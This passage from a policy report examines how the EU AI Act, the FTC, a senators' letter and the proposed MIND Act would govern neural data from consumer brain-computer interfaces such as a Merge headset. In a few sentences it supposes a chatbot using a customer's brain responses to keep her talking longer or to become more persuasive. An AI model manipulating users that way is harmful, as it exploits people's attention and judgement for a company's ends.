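The AI Act comes closest to addressing the fear of altered behaviour. It bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies only if the AI appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The recitals, which explain the law but do not create duties, mention that machine-brain interfaces could make such manipulation easier because they allow more control over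 what people perceive. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Each condition makes the ban harder to apply. If a chatbot used a customer's brain responses to choose replies that kept her talking for an extra hour a day, a regulator would have to show that the technique was manipulative, that it impaired her judgement and that the harm was significant. Stimulation that made her reckless with money would be a much clearer case.

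The EU's AI Act bans AI that infers emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This would probably stop a European employer or school from using a Merge headset to monitor people's moods. In other settings, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk and adds duties for its makers, though the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone those duties.

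### What the Federal Trade Commission can already do

In the United States, the FTC would be the main federal agency overseeing a consumer headset outside the FDA's jurisdiction. Even if Merge broke no promise, the FTC could act against an unfair practice. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

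Selling a hidden mood score to an insurer could meet the FTC's unfairness test. A customer who lost her insurance because of the score would have suffered a substantial injury, and she could not have avoided it if she did not know the score existed. Using the score to lengthen her conversations with a chatbot would be harder to challenge, because the FTC would have to show what injury the extra time caused.

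The FTC has used these powers in similar cases. In 2023 it accused BetterHelp, an online counselling company, of sharing customers' health information with advertisers after promising to keep it private, and the company agreed to pay $7.8 million. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from users' photos. A similar order could cover a decoder trained on improperly obtained brain recordings, whereas the Chilean judgment against Emotiv did not extend to decoders. But the FTC usually acts after harm has occurred, and Antonopoulos notes that it cannot directly regulate medical devices.

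Three Democratic senators asked it to do more in April 2025. The letter from Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Schumer, Markey Call on FTC to Protect Consumers’ Neural Data*, made six requests:

1. Investigate whether neurotechnology companies use unfair or deceptive practices.
2. Compel companies across the BCI industry to report how they handle data and who else can reach them, including brokers and foreign entities.
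3. Explain how existing privacy standards apply to neural data, particularly in products for teenagers.
4. Enforce the law on children's online privacy.
5. Start writing rules for neural data, with limits on uses such as AI training and profiling.
6. Make sure that wellness, medical and research products all meet basic standards of disclosure, even for anonymised data.

The request for compulsory reports may be the most useful because, unlike privacy policies, these reports could show what companies do in practice, including whether any has sold identifiable recordings. The senators wanted a reply within 30 days, but no public reply or FTC case against a neurotechnology company seems to have followed.

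The FTC has shown more interest in OpenAI, Merge's best-known investor. On 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House, Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the FTC would examine OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks later, International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that the companies had received subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking for internal documents and marketing materials. AI safety incidents prompted the inquiry, and nothing suggests that it extends to brain data, but it shows that the FTC can demand a company's internal records without a new law.

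A newer law bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies under their control, and lets the FTC seek financial penalties. The FTC had not brought a case under that law by April 2026, according to Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026).

### The MIND Act

In September 2025, the senators turned their concerns into a bill, the *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025*, or MIND Act. It would give the FTC up to $10 million to study neural data and a year to recommend how to regulate it. The bill would prepare for regulation without imposing duties on Merge or any other company, though *When Thought Becomes Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls it Congress's first serious attempt to regulate the industry.

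The study proposed in the US Senate bill would be especially relevant to Merge's plans. The bill warns about companies that combine neurotechnology, AI and digital platforms, as a partnership between Merge and OpenAI might. It asks the FTC to consider bans that would apply even with a user's consent, separate consent for training models of the brain, and the handling of recordings when a company is sold or goes bankrupt.

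Its definitions would also avoid the dispute over blood flow, because an ultrasound recording would fit one of two categories. "Neural data" means information obtained by measuring nervous system activity, and "other related data" covers bodily signals that are not direct measurements of that activity but can reveal a mental state.

Only federal agencies would face binding limits. Officials would write guidance on which uses of neurotechnology agencies may buy or operate, and agencies would later be banned from other uses. If each step took the maximum time, the ban would start about two years and eight months after the bill became law: a year for the FTC's report, 180 days for the guidance, 60 days to make it binding and another year before the ban took effect.

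The bill is unlikely to get that far in its present form. PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* lists it as having gone no further than the Senate Commerce Committee. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, supports the bill as a "valuable interim measure" but would prefer a comprehensive federal privacy law, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sens. Cantwell, Schumer, Markey Introduce Legislation to Shield Americans’ Brain Data*.

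### Which worries the proposals would address

The table compares these proposals with the four worries about Merge. Its last two rows, which are not part of the senators' plans, show what governments could achieve by extending existing rules.

| Proposal | Sale | Unwanted inference | Theft | Altered brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC investigation and compulsory reports | Could reveal and stop unfair sales | Could reveal hidden profiling | Could reveal poor security | Little, because the letter concerns data |
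| New FTC rules on neural data | Could limit transfers | Could limit profiling and AI training | Could require safeguards | None |
| MIND Act | Study only | Study only | Study only | Study of manipulation, with no safety limits |
| Section 524B duties for consumer headsets | None | None | Strong | Stops some intruders, but not the company |
| Ultrasound added to the EU's list of brain stimulators | None | None | Some | Independent assessment before sale |

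The senators' proposals are strongest on the sale of neural data, which is also the easiest harm to describe in a law, and weakest on altered brain activity. That weakness matters less in the United States, where the FDA already has authority over devices meant to change how the brain works, than in Europe, where device rules have a gap for ultrasound.

No row in the table covers an accidental disclosure, like the passing thought that reaches an AI agent in Bashkansky's scenario. Nobody has stolen or sold anything, and the customer may have consented to automatic sending. A design rule could help, for example by requiring the device to wait for a deliberate signal before sending text. None of the proposals would clearly stop a company from using brain responses to make a chatbot more persuasive if the customer had agreed and the harm was too small or gradual to prove. The MIND Act would only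 ask the FTC whether to ban such uses.

### Whether it is too early to regulate

Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, argues in *The MIND Act* (2025) that neural data alone are in many cases "benign" and that companies are not using them in worrying ways. The decoding experiments partly support this, since most recordings reveal little without a cooperative user and much other information. Lawmakers who act now would have to guess which uses will become harmful. Such guesses can go wrong. State legislators, for example, were thinking of electrodes when they wrote definitions that may not cover measurements of blood flow.

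Rules based on a wrong guess would harm patients most. Requiring users to confirm every sentence before it left the device would protect a healthy customer from sending a stray thought to an AI agent. But it would also slow down the paralysed man in California who speaks through his implant, and for whom each extra step takes effort. Requiring companies to delete recordings quickly could make his decoder less accurate, because the decoder needs recent data to recalibrate.

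Stricter rules would also burden researchers. If the law required consent for each named recipient, as Montana's does for the companies it covers, Kunz and colleagues could not have released their inner-speech data openly, because nobody can list every future recipient. Compliance also costs a small university spin-out proportionally more than a company as well funded as Merge, so strict rules might leave brain data with fewer, richer companies.

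These are good reasons to write rules carefully, but weaker reasons to wait. A company can copy or sell recordings made today, and a later law could not bring them back. Hardware is also hard to change. An implant may stay in the body for more than a decade, and a headset built to decode on a server cannot easily switch to decoding on the device.

Mathews and Kim, also of Cooley, argue that developers have a rare chance to build in encryption and authentication before BCIs reach a mass market, and that doing so avoids higher costs later. This also supports early security rules, though they may not have intended it to. They are confident that the industry is already building in these protections. If so, a law requiring them would cost responsible companies little and would mainly affect companies that lack them. There may be many of these, since most of the headset companies in the 2024 study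 did not mention encryption.

Regulators could also treat patients and consumers differently, since most of the burden of stricter rules falls on medical work and most of the gaps are in consumer products. Companies could have to decode on the device, limit profiling and wait for a deliberate signal once they sell to healthy people, while supervised trials could have more freedom to keep and share data. Security rules should already apply during trials, because participants are likely to have the most sensitive devices and the longest recordings, and an implant is much harder to remove than a headset.
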